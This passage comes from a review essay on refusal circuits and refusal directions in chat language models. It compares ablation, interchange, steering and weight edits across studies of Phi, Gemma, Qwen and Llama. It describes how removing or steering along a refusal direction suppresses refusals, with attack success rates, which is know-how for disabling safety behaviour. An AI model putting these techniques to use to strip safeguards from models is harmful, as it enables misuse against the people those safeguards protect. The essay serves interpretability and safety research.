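| Intervention in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| L13.H7 alone | 32 of 33 |
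| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

The head with the strongest interchange effect in Phi had no clear effect by itself. With 33 responses per condition, the 95 per cent interval for its effect runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8, so a moderate effect remains possible. The ten heads together had a very large effect, but the experiment did not compare them with a random group of ten heads.

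The internal and behavioural results differ more sharply in Gemma. Its leading head had the highest necessity of the three, but intervening on all the selected bands of heads lowered refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, by automated labels. An internal effect of 8 per cent of a gap is compatible with an unchanged refusal rate, because the gap concerns the probability of a particular answer, and a model can still refuse after a sizeable change in that probability.

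Frank also checked whether the change in Phi's coordinate along a direction for sensitive content could predict which responses would change. Across all conditions, this shift correlated with refusal at 0.43, but the correlation was −0.09 once he removed the average differences between conditions. The shift helped distinguish strong interventions from weak ones, but it did not predict which prompts the model would stop refusing. In three of the five conditions, nearly all the responses had the same label, so there was little variation to predict.

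### Is interchange the only reliable test?

In the abstract of *How Alignment Routes* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Frank writes that "at scale, interchange is the only reliable audit", because ablating single heads has up to 58 times less effect in the largest model and misses heads that interchange finds. In the current version of the paper, he says only that interchange remains informative as the effects of ablation weaken.

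The other intervention, which the current version calls directional, reduces a head's coordinate along a direction for sensitive content. Frank compares both tests in four pairs of smaller and larger models. In the table below, the middle column gives the strongest head's effect in the original units, and the last column gives the necessity of the head selected using interchange.

| Smaller and larger model | Directional effect | Interchange necessity |
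|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 to 0.129 | 8.4% to 1.9% |
| Phi-4-mini and Phi-4 | 1.422 to 0.083 | 3.4% to 2.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 to 0.105 | 1.1% to 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 to 0.016 | 2.4% to 1.3% |

The directional effect falls in all four pairs, by factors of about 1.3 to 57. Interchange necessity falls in three of them, by less, and rises in the fourth. The two columns are hard to compare because the directional effect is an absolute change in log-probability, while necessity is a share of the gap, and the gap can differ between models. The directional effect was still 0.382 in Llama-3.3-70B, higher than in several models a tenth of its size.

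The evidence supports the milder version. Frank ran interchange only on the ten Qwen heads that the directional test ranked highest, and L17.H17 was sixth on that list. Interchange therefore reordered candidates that the directional test had already found. The interchange tests in the larger models have no matching behavioural results, so they can't show that interchange reliably predicts what those models will refuse.

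### Redundancy and thresholds

Removing one head from Phi has no visible effect, while intervening on ten changes most responses. This has at least two possible explanations. The heads may be redundant, with several carrying the same signal and any one of them being enough. Or each may contribute separately to a total far above the level needed for refusal.

Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the refusal log-odds and the rest of the model contributes −3, for a total of 7. Removing one head lowers the total to 6, and the model still refuses almost every time. Removing all ten lowers it to −3, and the model almost always answers. These heads are not redundant, since each has the same effect whatever happens to the others. Removing one seems to have little effect only because the researcher is counting refusals. If the heads were redundant, as in the earlier arrangement where either of two heads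 could trigger refusal, removing one would leave the log-odds unchanged as well. Measuring the log-odds after each removal could therefore help tell the two explanations apart, whereas the human labels for Phi are consistent with both.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that measures with only two outcomes can mislead in two ways. Important contributors may seem irrelevant because none of them crosses the threshold alone, or one contributor among many may seem to be the whole mechanism because it happens to push the model over the threshold. The second error occurs in the toy model. On a type B request, z and w each supply half of the total, but removing either one ends the refusal, so a removal test on z alone makes z look like the entire cause.

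As with the backup heads in GPT-2, a redundant component's importance depends on what else the researcher has removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this dependence to find backup components. It starts from a disabled component and looks for others whose removal now matters more than before.

### A component's level and its contrast

Removal and interchange can disagree even without a threshold, because they change a component by different amounts. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives these amounts for an idealised network. Each component i writes a number αᵢ(x) on input x, a fixed weight βᵢ converts it into an effect on the output, and the network adds up the effects. Then

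- removing component i changes the output by −βᵢ αᵢ(base)
- swapping it changes the output by βᵢ (αᵢ(source) − αᵢ(base)).

The effect of removing a component depends on its activation level on the base input, while the effect of an interchange depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs. Either quantity can be large when the other is small, so the two tests can disagree.

Khemais constructs a case in which swapping any single component changes the decision but removing any single component does not. A refusal version could have two heads that each write −0.5 on a harmless request and 1 on a harmful one, in a model that refuses when their sum is above zero.

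| Intervention on one of the heads | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, answers | 2, refuses |
| Remove it | −0.5, answers | 1, refuses |
| Give it the value from the other request | 0.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses |

Removing either head alone doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to matter. But swapping a harmful value into either head during the harmless request can cause a refusal. Swapping a harmless value into one head during the harmful request doesn't change the decision, because the other head keeps the sum above zero.

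The tests disagree in the opposite direction for the earlier example of a part that helps the model produce English, because it has a high level and no contrast. If a head writes 3 on every request and the rest of the model writes −1 on a harmful one, removing the head lowers the total from 2 to −1 and the model answers, but swapping its output between requests changes nothing.

In a real transformer, the effects of components do not simply add up. For example, changing a head also changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and compared the results of 39 removals with the idealised model's predictions. The predictions tended to be worse when the components interacted more, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The formulas therefore show why the two tests can disagree, but they can't reliably predict the size of the disagreement in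 a large chat model.

### Compensation by later layers

Later parts of a network may also change what they do after a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2, but this result means it can't be the only cause of such behaviour.

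The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 per cent from that study. At that rate, removing a head that directly adds 2 to a logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) argues that this is less damaging for circuit research than it sounds, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after a large reduction. Components of middling importance are easier to misjudge, since some receive more compensation than others. Compensation is sometimes complete or even excessive, so if removing a head leaves the output unchanged, the head may have been unimportant, or it may have been important and fully replaced.

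Frank's results may include an example of compensation, though he does not describe it that way. Removing the leading head weakened most of the later heads he had selected, but in each model one of them pushed more strongly towards refusal. In Qwen, five heads fell by a combined 0.060 and the sixth rose by 0.018, which would offset about 30% of the loss.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the network doesn't react to damage, as the word "compensate" suggests it does. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false and identified one or two neurons in each model that carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons in steps and measured how much selected later components contributed.

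Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and their contributions changed roughly linearly with the core neurons' signal. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these counterweights because they oppose the core neurons in proportion to that signal. Counterweights are already active in the intact model. When a researcher removes the core signal, they stop opposing it, so the output falls by less than the core's direct contribution, which looks like repair even though no component has switched on.

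The contribution of a backup that waited for a failure would stay flat and then rise, rather than follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to each component's contributions at three signal levels, and these lines predicted the contributions at two levels in between with a median error of 9 per cent of the component's range. In their reanalysis of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a waiting backup in these cases, but the main experiments cover only one task with a one-word answer, and a refusal that develops over many tokens may behave differently.

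If later components offset a component's output in proportion to its size, they reduce the measured effect of interchange as well as removal, because a swap also changes the signal they receive. Both tests then measure the same reduced effect for the same change in signal, and the reduction is a real property of the intact network. Both results differ from direct output attribution, which measures only what the component itself writes. Compensation would make removal and interchange disagree if some later component responded specifically to a missing or abnormal value, since a swap would supply a normal one.

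### Values that no request produces

Ahmad and colleagues express every intervention as a dose, which makes it easier to see how far a replacement value lies from normal ones. For a harmful request and a matched harmless one, let a₁ and a₀ be the component's values and m their midpoint. Replacing the value on the harmful request with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a₁ − a₀).

If a component is 4 on the harmful request and 2 on the harmless one, a dose of 1 leaves it at 4, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two requests, and a dose of −1 sets it to its harmless value, 2.

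| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Mean of the two requests | 3 | 0 |
| Value from the harmless request | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 |

Zero ablation here pushes the component well past its harmless value, to a level that neither request produces, so it does more than remove the sign of harm. If the harmless value were 3.8 instead of 2, the dose would be −39. A study that sets a component to zero on a hundred requests therefore applies a hundred different doses that the researcher did not choose. Any loss of refusals may then be due to the abnormal value and not to the missing sign of harm. In the toy model, by contrast, zero is the harmless value, and removal and interchange agree wherever they make the same change.

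Frank's directional intervention is also stronger than removal. It subtracts five times the head's coordinate, so a coordinate of 4 becomes −16. That may be one reason it ranks Qwen's heads differently from interchange, putting L22.H7 first and L17.H17 sixth.

Addition can take a component outside its normal range in the same way. In the toy model, adding 2 to w makes the model refuse harmless requests, but w never exceeds 1 on real requests. At its highest normal value, w cannot cause a refusal on a harmless request, so its perfect score on the addition test comes entirely from a value outside that range.

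Interchange can still produce abnormal combinations. In the toy model, four of the nine swaps give a pair of numbers that no request produces. Both failures occur at one such pair, (1, 0), so a defender of the original claim might object that the network never has to handle it. But the claim is that w plays no part. If that were so, lowering w from 1 to 0 while z stays at 1 would not turn a refusal into an answer.

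The swap with a type B base and a type A source has the opposite problem. It counts as a success, but its total of 3 is higher than any request produces. Replacing both numbers would give the type A state and a total of 2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test directions learned with distributed alignment search. It compares the effect of swapping along the learned direction with the effect of swapping the entire state, which brings over everything the network computed at that point.

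In 1,103 cases, the learned direction had an excessive effect by this standard. In 555 of them, it was also significantly more accurate than the full swap, which is suspicious because part of a state should not reproduce the source's behaviour better than the whole state does. In 317 cases, both swaps had an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent on the test pairs, so only the size of the effect showed that the learned direction was doing more than the network does by itself.

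## How do refusal circuits score when they are tested as circuits?

The most detailed circuit scores for refusal come from Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, who studied the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They start from a refusal direction at layer 15 and look for two circuits. The reconstruction circuit contains connections before layer 15 that set the coordinate along this direction, and the transmission circuit contains later connections that carry a change in that coordinate to the output.

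An edge is a connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one. There are 260,956 candidate edges before layer 15, too many to corrupt one at a time, so the researchers estimate each edge's importance with a method from Hanna and colleagues. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output between the corrupted and clean runs by the sensitivity of the output measure to that edge, averaged over five points between the two runs. If a component's output rises by 2 and the measure rises by an average of 0.3 per unit, the edge scores 0.6. The researchers keep the highest-scoring edges, then measure the faithfulness score F and the ablation loss N by actually intervening on the model, using prompts that played no part in the selection.

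### Rebuilding the refusal coordinate

For the reconstruction circuit, the clean run is the model's ordinary response to a harmful request, and the corrupted run repeats the request with the refusal direction removed at every layer. The output measure is the coordinate at layer 15, summed over the tokens of the prompt. A connected circuit of 699 edges, or 0.27 per cent of the candidate edges, reaches an F of 98.8 per cent and an N of 93.9 per cent on 64 new prompts. Both scores are based on this internal coordinate, so they don't measure whether the model refuses.

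Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested refusal behaviour with a larger set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, which need not form unbroken paths from the input. The model refused 93.8 per cent of the prompts normally and 6.3 per cent with the direction removed. It refused 95.3 per cent when only these edges kept their clean values, and 20.3 per cent when only these edges were corrupted. On the same scale as F and N, the last two rates are equivalent to 102 and 84 per cent.

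They then asked how much of the damage they could repair by restoring the coordinate alone.

| Condition | Mean refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.94 |
| Coordinate removed at layer 15 only | −4.06 |
| Direction removed at every layer | −12.64 |
| 3,000 selected edges corrupted | −9.73 |
| Matched random edges corrupted (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected edges corrupted, coordinate restored at layer 15 | 4.10 |
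| Selected edges corrupted, whole state restored at layer 15 | 4.94 |

Corrupting the selected edges lowers the log-odds by 14.7, and restoring the coordinate recovers 13.8 of that, or 94.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 90.7 to 97.6). Corrupting random sets of 3,000 edges doesn't produce the same loss. The corrupted edges all lie before layer 15, so restoring the whole state has to recover everything, and that row is only a check on the procedure.

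Removing the coordinate at layer 15 in an otherwise intact model lowers the log-odds by 9.0, but restoring it after the edge corruption raises them by 13.8. Perhaps later layers use the rest of the intact state to rebuild part of the refusal signal, or perhaps corrupting the edges pushes the coordinate below zero, so that restoring it is a larger change than removing it.

This choice of corruption makes a high share easier to reach. Removing the refusal direction damages the model mainly along that direction, so it is not very surprising that restoring the same coordinate repairs most of the damage. Replacing the harmful request with a harmless one would change much more of the model's state. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu accordingly limit their claim to recovery after this corruption, and do not claim to have found how harmful content normally produces the coordinate.

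### Transmitting a steering effect

In the transmission experiment, the model is steered away from refusing in the "clean" run and left unsteered in the "corrupted" run. Both runs receive the same response text. At each position where they prefer different next tokens, the experiment compares the logits of those two tokens. A circuit of 8,000 edges, 4.1 per cent of the 194,117 candidates, reaches an F of 87.1 per cent, above the conventional threshold of 85 per cent, and an N of 99.7 per cent.

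| Steering in Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.4% |
| Through all edges | 3.1% |
| Through the 8,000 selected edges only | 9.4% |
| Through a matched random circuit only | 98.4% |
| Through all edges except the selected ones | 98.4% |
| Through all edges except the random ones | 7.8% |

This is strong evidence that steering works through the selected edges, but much weaker evidence that the model uses them to refuse without steering. A signal added at layer 15 has to reach the output through some later edges, whether or not the model normally uses those edges to refuse. To test refusal without steering, one would compute F for the same edges, with a harmful request as the clean run and a matched harmless request as the corrupted run. The refusal experiments do not include this comparison.

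In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) introduced the method of comparing steered and unsteered runs token by token, and applied it to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered the models towards compliance on harmful requests and towards refusal on harmless ones, and kept the cases where the response changed. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the edges from the steering layer onwards were enough to reach an F of 85 per cent. Random circuits twice that size, tested in Gemma and Llama, scored below 10 per cent.

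Cheng and colleagues also derived refusal directions in three ways. One takes the difference between average activations, and the other two train a direction on example responses. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular), but their circuits overlapped heavily. For any two circuits, at least about 90 per cent of the edges in the smaller one were also in the larger one, and a circuit found for one direction transmitted the effects of the others well. Perhaps all three directions feed into the model's own route to refusal. The shared edges might instead carry most signals from that layer to the output, whatever their meaning. Testing a direction for an unrelated trait would help to separate these explanations, but the study tested only refusal.

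Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests one way steered and unaided refusal might differ. An attention head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it reads, and values that determine what it copies from them. Steering lost 8.8 per cent of its effect on average, measured by attack success rate, when they held all the scores at their unsteered levels, and 64 per cent when they held the values there instead. Steering adds the same direction at every token, so a head can copy it from any of them. A model that refuses unaided has to find the harmful part of the request, and its attention scores may matter more for that. If so, a steering circuit would leave out this step.

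### Similar scores, different behaviour

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also compared their two-stage approach with a search for a single circuit from input to output. Both approaches corrupt the model by removing the direction at every layer and measure the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The two-stage circuit joins the 699 edges before layer 15 to a new set of later edges, not the 8,000 that transmit steering.

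| Total edges | F, two-stage circuit | F, direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

The largest model wrote full responses to 64 prompts. It refused 98.4 per cent of them normally and 31.3 per cent with the direction removed. With only the two-stage circuit intact, it refused 90.6 per cent, which keeps 88 per cent of the difference between those two rates. With only the direct circuit intact, it refused 51.6 per cent, which keeps 30 per cent of the difference. The two circuits were therefore 58 points apart on this behavioural measure, compared with 14.5 points in F.

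The shape of the log-odds scale can account for much of this. If the clean and corrupted averages are the 4.94 and −12.64 measured earlier, a circuit has to recover 72 per cent of the gap before a refusal opening is as likely as not. At 71.1 per cent, the direct circuit has log-odds of −0.1, or a 47 per cent chance of a refusal opening. At 85.6 per cent, the two-stage circuit has log-odds of 2.4, or a 92 per cent chance. Both chances are close to the observed refusal rates, but the calculation is rough because average log-odds do not determine an average probability. It also fails for the fully corrupted model, which should almost never refuse by this calculation but refused nearly a third of the prompts.

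That last rate also affects the percentages. In the earlier test of 3,000 edges, removing the direction left a refusal rate of 6.3 per cent instead of 31.3. With 6.3 per cent as the baseline, the direct circuit would keep 49 per cent of the difference, even though the model's responses would be the same. Corrupting only the two-stage circuit lowered refusals to 3.1 per cent, well below the rate with the direction removed everywhere. Mixing clean and corrupted activations can evidently disrupt refusal more than a fully corrupted run.

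The direct circuit's F fell when it grew from 8,699 to 10,699 edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains how this can happen on a single input. A small circuit may match the model's output by chance, and adding edges can move its output away from the model's even as its computation becomes more like the model's. A higher F also does not always identify the better of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by the same method and reports cases in which the more faithful one performs worse on new prompts. In one group of such pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. The refusal circuits, however, rank the same by F as by behaviour.

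The direct method finds a connected circuit of comparable quality, with an F of 86.5 per cent, but it needs 21,605 edges, about twice as many as the two-stage circuit. With the direct circuit alone, the model refused 75 per cent of the prompts in a test of only 16. The two-stage circuit passes the entire state at layer 15 from its first part to its second, so its success doesn't show that the refusal coordinate carries everything the later layers need. The results also come from one model, and the search returns one high-scoring circuit when there may be others.

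### The contrast with sycophancy

In the same model, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the model each question twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100.

Sycophancy looks at least as simple as refusal when judged by transmission alone. A circuit of 2,998 edges carries steering along a layer-20 direction with an F of 91.6 per cent and an N of 99.7 per cent. Steering lowers the average rating from 80.2 to 38.7 through every edge, to 39.4 through this circuit alone, and only to 79.7 through a matched random circuit.

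They then tested how much of the natural difference between the two instructions passes through the same direction. While the model processed a stored answer under the sycophantic instruction, they replaced part of its layer-20 state with the corresponding part from the other instruction. They measured the model's preference for a sycophantic answer over a normal one as a difference in average log-probability per token. It was 0.251 under one instruction and −0.146 under the other.

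| Part of the layer-20 state replaced | Share of the natural effect removed |
|---|---|
| The coordinate along the steering direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| The whole state | 80.8% |

A direction that steers sycophancy well therefore carries less than a third of the instruction's normal effect. The shares come from separate interventions, so they need not add up. Replacing the whole state still leaves about a fifth of the effect in place, possibly because the replacement covered only the answer tokens and later layers could still use the original instruction.

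The circuits for the natural difference are also much larger. One with 9,776 edges has an F of only 16.9 per cent, although its N is 101.1 per cent. Another with nearly 100,000 edges reaches an F of 76.8 per cent, still below the usual threshold. F and N can differ this much when a signal has to pass through many steps in a row. In a chain of ten links, cutting any one link stops the signal, so each link has an N of 100 per cent. But a single intact link transmits nothing if the other nine are cut, so its F is zero. A small part of a long process can therefore have an N close to 100 per cent.

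The 94.2 per cent for refusal and the 29.7 per cent for sycophancy measure different things, so comparing them does not show that refusal runs through a single coordinate and sycophancy does not. The refusal figure measures recovery from damage made along the refusal direction, while the sycophancy figure measures a share of the difference between two real instructions. The same replacement between a harmful request and a matched harmless one might give refusal a much lower figure.

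There is some evidence of a real difference between sycophancy and refusal. Even after an artificial corruption, a connected circuit needed 16,451 edges to rebuild the prompt-based sycophancy coordinate, compared with 699 for refusal. For the layer-20 direction, the largest circuit tested, with 14,656 edges, reached an F of only 77.1 per cent. However, the refusal corruption removed the refusal direction at every layer, while the sycophancy corruption replaced only the selected coordinate. The researchers warn that edge counts from unmatched tests are not directly comparable.

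### Many different parts can raise refusal

Two more studies identify parts of a network that matter for refusal and test them by changing the weights. They measure the refusal rate rather than the share of a gap.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, audited methods for ranking rows of weights. Each row computes one number in a layer, and setting the row to zero silences that number. They looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse more harmful requests. They call a selection sufficient if zeroing it has this effect, and specific if zeroing equally many random rows in each layer does not. On Llama-3.1-8B, one ranking method gave these results:

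| Harm category | Refusals, selected rows zeroed | Refusals, random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The random control shows that the choice of rows matters, not just the choice of layers. The contrast is less convincing for medical and legal requests, because the intervention there zeroed a tenth of the rows and the model's score on maths problems fell to zero. Such damage alone can lower refusal rates, which would make the random control look worse than it should. Refusals of harmless but difficult requests in another benchmark also rose, from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent.

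Two ranking methods both succeeded, though the rows they shared made up only 3 to 6 per cent of all the rows that either one selected. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many separate sets are sufficient, and they say they do not test whether any set is necessary or unique. Zeroing the selected rows increases refusal, so these rows may suppress refusal, and the parts that produce it may be different.

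Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used a circuit search to decide which weights to retrain so that a model refuses one category of harm more often. The main text reports no faithfulness score for the circuit. To validate it, they also retrained the lowest-ranked components in the same way. On Llama-3.1-8B, retraining the highest-ranked components gave refusal rates on harmful requests about 20 points higher than retraining the lowest-ranked ones, averaged over five categories.

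Subtracting refusals of harmless requests gives the refusal gap, which makes the evidence look weaker. These averages follow from the rates in the paper:

| Components retrained | Mean refusal gap, Llama-3.1-8B | Mean refusal gap, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 points | 22 points |
| Lowest-ranked | 43 points | 57 points |
| No restriction to a circuit | 57 points | 61 points |
| Highest-ranked | 59 points | 63 points |

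In Gemma, retraining the components that supposedly mattered least produced most of the improvement. In both models, retraining without the circuit did almost as well on average as retraining within it, though retraining within it did clearly better in some categories. Training can probably build refusal into many parts of a network, so successfully retraining a chosen part is weak evidence that the original model relied on that part.

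In their circuit search, Kasliwal and colleagues also compare two unusual runs of the same harmful request, one with the opening of a refusal appended and the other with the opening of a compliant answer. The search may therefore find components that continue a refusal and miss those that determine whether one begins. The circuits for different harm categories overlap far more than chance would predict. On average, two categories share 57 per cent of the channels selected for either, compared with about 11 per cent for random sets of the same size. This overlap could reflect a common mechanism for refusing or just the similar wording of refusals. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that redundant pathways may remain.

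### A recovery of 0.65 in a multilingual model

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a "recovery" of 0.65 (95 per cent interval 0.50 to 0.78) for Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Steering along a direction for harmfulness made the model refuse 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, while a random direction of the same size did so for about 13 per cent. Steering along the harmfulness direction also made the model refuse 4 per cent of harmless requests. Recovery resembles a faithfulness score, but the whole network was running, so it doesn't measure what any circuit can do alone.

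The steering had to continue throughout the response. Adding the direction at one layer in a single pass raised the log-probability of refusal tokens by 1.7 at that layer, but at the output it was 1.3 lower than without steering. A score taken only at the end of the prompt would have suggested that the direction does not increase refusal. This may be specific to models that reason before they answer, since their first token does not normally start a refusal.

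Kompella and Mahajan also describe a circuit in the last layer of a model that passes each token through a few of many small networks called experts. According to their attribution scores, the experts promote refusal and the attention heads suppress it. Halving the attention output turned 54 per cent of the answered harmful requests into refusals and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Doubling the experts' output turned 50 per cent into refusals, but this test used only six prompts and the responses were degraded. Editing individual heads had almost no effect, although most of those responses ended before the model had either refused or complied.

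These results support the claim that last-layer attention opposes refusal, but they don't show that the experts and heads could produce refusal without the rest of the network.

### Features that matter only after others are removed

Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found direct signs of redundancy in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a large set of features, most of which are zero on any given input. For each harmful prompt, they searched for a small set of features whose ablation turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Across 861 prompts, they found such a set for 33 per cent in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama.

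Of the features Prakash and colleagues selected, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. When they ablated only the active features, successes fell from about 600 prompts to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though setting a feature to zero does nothing if it is already zero. They infer that ablating the active features causes others to switch on and preserve the refusal.

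This looks like the kind of backup, inactive until needed, that Ahmad and colleagues did not find in their true-or-false task, where later components mostly responded in proportion to the signal. The two findings may be compatible, because an autoencoder feature stays at exactly zero until the activation beneath it passes a threshold, so a gradual change in the network can look like a feature suddenly switching on. Recording those features at several strengths of ablation would show whether the underlying activation changes steadily. Either way, a test on the intact model would miss features that help maintain refusal once others are ablated.

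### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion compares the circuit with the whole model after the same parts are removed from both. None of these refusal studies varies the parts removed in this way.

| Study | Closest test of completeness | Closest test of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | N, which corrupts the whole circuit | Comparison of circuits of several sizes |
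| Cheng and colleagues | F for all the edges outside the circuit | Comparison of circuits of several sizes |
| Eswar and colleagues | None | None |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | None | None |
| Kompella and Mahajan | None | Edits to single heads |
| Prakash and colleagues | Ablation with and without inactive features | Pruning of features in blocks of five |

Cheng and colleagues say their test validates completeness because the edges outside the circuit score close to zero. But keeping only those edges clean is the same as corrupting only the circuit, so the result is equivalent to an N close to 100 per cent, and it checks just one subset, the entire circuit.

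That check can miss a backup that depends on part of the circuit. Suppose early edges in the circuit detect harm and late edges turn that signal into a refusal, while a backup outside the circuit can also read the early signal. Corrupting the whole circuit also removes the backup's input, so the model stops refusing and N is 100 per cent. The completeness test would reveal a difference when only the late edges are corrupted, because the backup still works in the full model, while the isolated circuit has no backup and stops refusing.

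*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* treats completeness as the closest available measure of whether a circuit follows the model's algorithm, but calls it computationally intractable. Testing a sample of subsets, as Wang and colleagues did, would still be feasible. For the 699-edge circuit, testing 100 subsets on 64 prompts would take 12,800 runs, half with the isolated circuit and half with the full model. This could find a failure of the kind just described, though it could not prove completeness.

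Minimality also has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a circuit that contains at least one indispensable part, one that fails when any single part is removed, and one that is the smallest possible. A circuit of the second kind may not be the smallest, because removing several parts together can leave a working circuit. Prakash and colleagues come closest to the original criterion, since they measure how much a block of features changes the probability of "I" while other features are ablated. An unimportant feature can still remain after pruning if it shares a block with an important one.

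Comparing circuit sizes is even less informative about individual edges. The two-stage circuit for Qwen had to grow from 8,199 to 10,699 edges to pass the 85 per cent threshold, so almost a quarter of its edges together raised faithfulness (F) by only 1.2 points.

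## Do ablation and steering results show that refusal runs through a single direction?

The claim that refusal runs through a single direction has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the model has one refusal variable and one direction carries it, so every refusal, whatever its reason, depends on the coordinate along that direction. In the weak form, the claim is only that intervening on one direction is enough to switch refusal off and on.

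Arditi and colleagues' ablation and addition experiments directly support only the weak form of the claim. They describe their work as an existence proof and acknowledge that "the semantic meaning of these directions remains unclear". They call the direction a refusal direction because changing it affects whether the model refuses, but it could represent harm, danger or something hard to name.

### Which value counts as "off"?

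Ablation sets the coordinate to zero, on the assumption that zero means no refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, reject this assumption because typical activations are often far from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant fixes the point from which one measures refusal. If a₀ is the mean coordinate on harmless requests and a₁ the mean on harmful ones, their intervention sets the coordinate to

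z_new = a₀ + α(a₁ − a₀),

so α = 0 gives the harmless mean and α = 1 the harmful mean, whatever the request. With invented means of 3 and 7, the interventions compare as follows.

| Intervention | Typical harmless request | Typical harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the difference of 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Affine, α = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Affine, α = 1 | 7 | 7 |

Marshall and colleagues tested ten models and used another language model to label refusals. In one, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation produced nonsense, while the affine version with α = 0 produced coherent text. A researcher who tried only ablation might have concluded that this model has no usable refusal direction.

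Marshall and colleagues base their argument on refusal rates and on whether the text makes sense. It contradicts neither form of the claim, since the intervention still uses one direction, but it corrects the weak form by specifying what "off" means. Under the strong form, the coordinate carries the whole decision, so harmful and harmless requests with the same coordinate should be refused equally often. In Llama 3 8B, the two refusal rates were much closer than with simple addition, but they nearly coincided only at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, beyond the mean of either kind of request. At more ordinary values, something besides the coordinate still distinguished the requests. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be imperfect or that the intervention may not remove all the information.

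The weak form has exceptions too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that ablation is less reliable in models that reason before answering, and that it typically lowers their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent of the original value. Ablation therefore affects more than refusal in these models. Llama-2's low attack success rate (ASR) with its default system prompt also suggests that the weak form depends on the model and the conditions.

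### Many directions can pass the same tests

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They count a direction as a refusal direction only if adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it ends refusals of harmful requests while leaving replies to harmless ones unchanged.

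They found cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. They drew 256 directions from each cone and measured ASR after ablating each one. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, but the least effective directions were much weaker in cones with more dimensions.

This contradicts the idea that only one direction can pass the usual tests. It need not contradict the strong form, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two perpendicular coordinates, a and b, are both 0 on a harmless request and both 1 on a harmful one, and that later layers add them and refuse if the sum is at least 1.5. A direction at angle θ between the two axes has components cos θ and sin θ. Ablating it on the harmful request leaves a sum of

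2 − (cos θ + sin θ)²,

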